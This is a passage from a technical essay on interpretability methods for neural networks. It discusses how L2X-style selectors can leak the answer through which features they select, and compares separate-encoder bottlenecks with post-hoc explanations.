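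Another response is to train a new network on the altered images, so that they resemble its training data. This test, known as ROAR, takes a lot of computation, and it measures how well a new network can predict from the remaining pixels rather than how the original network uses them.

### When the selection gives away the answer

Training a new network also allows a subtler failure. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, an earlier method in which one network selects parts of the input and another predicts from them. They trained it on handwritten digits and let it select only one pixel. Its predictions were 96% correct, although no single pixel can identify a digit.

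The selector received the whole image, so it could classify the digit itself and then pick a pixel whose position encoded the answer, and the predictor learned this code. The 784 possible positions can encode 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that when such a method's loss penalizes each selected feature, the input determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal solution never selects more than one feature. ROAR can miss this problem because the new network it trains can learn the code too.

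Bang and colleagues' method trains its selector and predictor together in the same way, and they describe L2X as their own method with β set to zero. Their method penalizes information in the selection, but too weakly to stop the selector from encoding the answer in it. Signalling whether a review is positive takes at most 1 bit, which adds at most 0.1 to the loss at their β of 0.1 and can supply the entire answer. The single bottleneck on an XOR gate had the same defect, since the smallest message that sufficed was a copy of the output.

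A selector can also omit an important input from its explanations. Let A, B and C be fair bits, and let Y equal A when C is 0 and B when C is 1. The selector reads C, then passes the predictor only A when C is 0 and only B when C is 1. The predictor is always right, but C never appears in an explanation, even though it always determines which bit Y equals. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example in which a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk.

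Their remedy is a separate evaluator that learns to predict from random subsets of the input. Because the subsets are random, the pattern of included features contains no information about the answer, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the answer from that pattern. Its training data also consists of incomplete inputs, so later ones aren't unlike what it was trained on. If it had to identify a digit from one pixel, it could use only what that pixel shows.

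The post-hoc methods with a frozen network are safer here, since the later layers never train on the noise and can't learn a code. But Schulz's procedure adjusts λ using the whole image and the chosen class, so it might find a pattern of noise that pushes the network towards that class. One could test this by explaining a wrong class. If the probability rose just as close to 1, a high probability would be poor evidence that the map shows the reasons for the original answer. IBCircuit avoids this problem because its λs are the same for every sentence in a task and so can't carry information about a particular one.

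### Do separate encoders escape the problem?

In the distributed bottleneck, the encoder for a component receives that component and nothing else. In symbols,

$$p(u_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_N,y) = p(u_i\,|\,x_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad I(U_i;Y) \le I(X_i;Y).$$

No message can contain more information about the answer than its own component does. If the components were the pixels in an image of a digit, a network that used one pixel could base its prediction only on how dark that pixel was.

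The method also handles the example with A, B and C correctly. The encoder for A doesn't receive C, so it can't use C's value to determine when to transmit information about A. Knowing A alone gives 0.19 bits about Y, any two of the inputs give 0.5 bits, and only all three give the full bit. To predict Y exactly, the network needs one bit about each input, so the allocation includes C. C alone gives no information about Y, so a tight bottleneck may still drop it, but the predictions then get worse and the distributed information plane shows the loss.

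So separate encoders avoid this form of signalling, as long as nothing has mixed the components beforehand. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, each bottleneck comes after attention has combined many patches, so a message to one patch can contain a conclusion about the whole image. The data can also contain a selection that someone else made. In the intensive-care table, for example, a filled-in PF ratio often reflected a decision by staff who had looked at the whole patient.

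### Explaining the model in use, or using a model that is easier to explain

The argument for post-hoc methods is that they explain a decision made by the model people have to answer for. A restricted substitute may not make the same decision. A post-hoc method also doesn't reduce accuracy, because the noise is present only during the analysis, and for one image it takes about a hundred runs of the network instead of a new round of training.

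Training under restriction yields measurements that describe the network's normal operation, because the noise is present throughout training and in every prediction. If the allocation shows a tenth of a bit for a column, the network never gets more than that from it. Schulz's guarantee is weaker because it concerns what information the frozen network could do without, under conditions absent from its training. A sweep also describes a relationship across a whole dataset, whereas most post-hoc maps describe one input.

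The conflict disappears if the restricted network can replace the one in use, because the explanation then describes the model that makes the predictions. Whether the replacement is acceptable depends on how much accuracy is lost. For the glass, twenty bits were enough to match a strong competing model, but few bicycle operators would accept the errors of the four-bit approximation.

If replacing the deployed network is impractical, an analyst can still use the restricted network to decide what to look for in the deployed one, and can often test for it on real data without adding noise or grey squares. For example, the two-bit approximation of the bike rentals groups the hours in the middle of the night together. An analyst could take night-time rows with similar weather and compare the deployed model's predictions across those hours. If the predictions hardly differ, the deployed model also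 makes little use of the distinction between those hours, at least on the inputs it normally receives.
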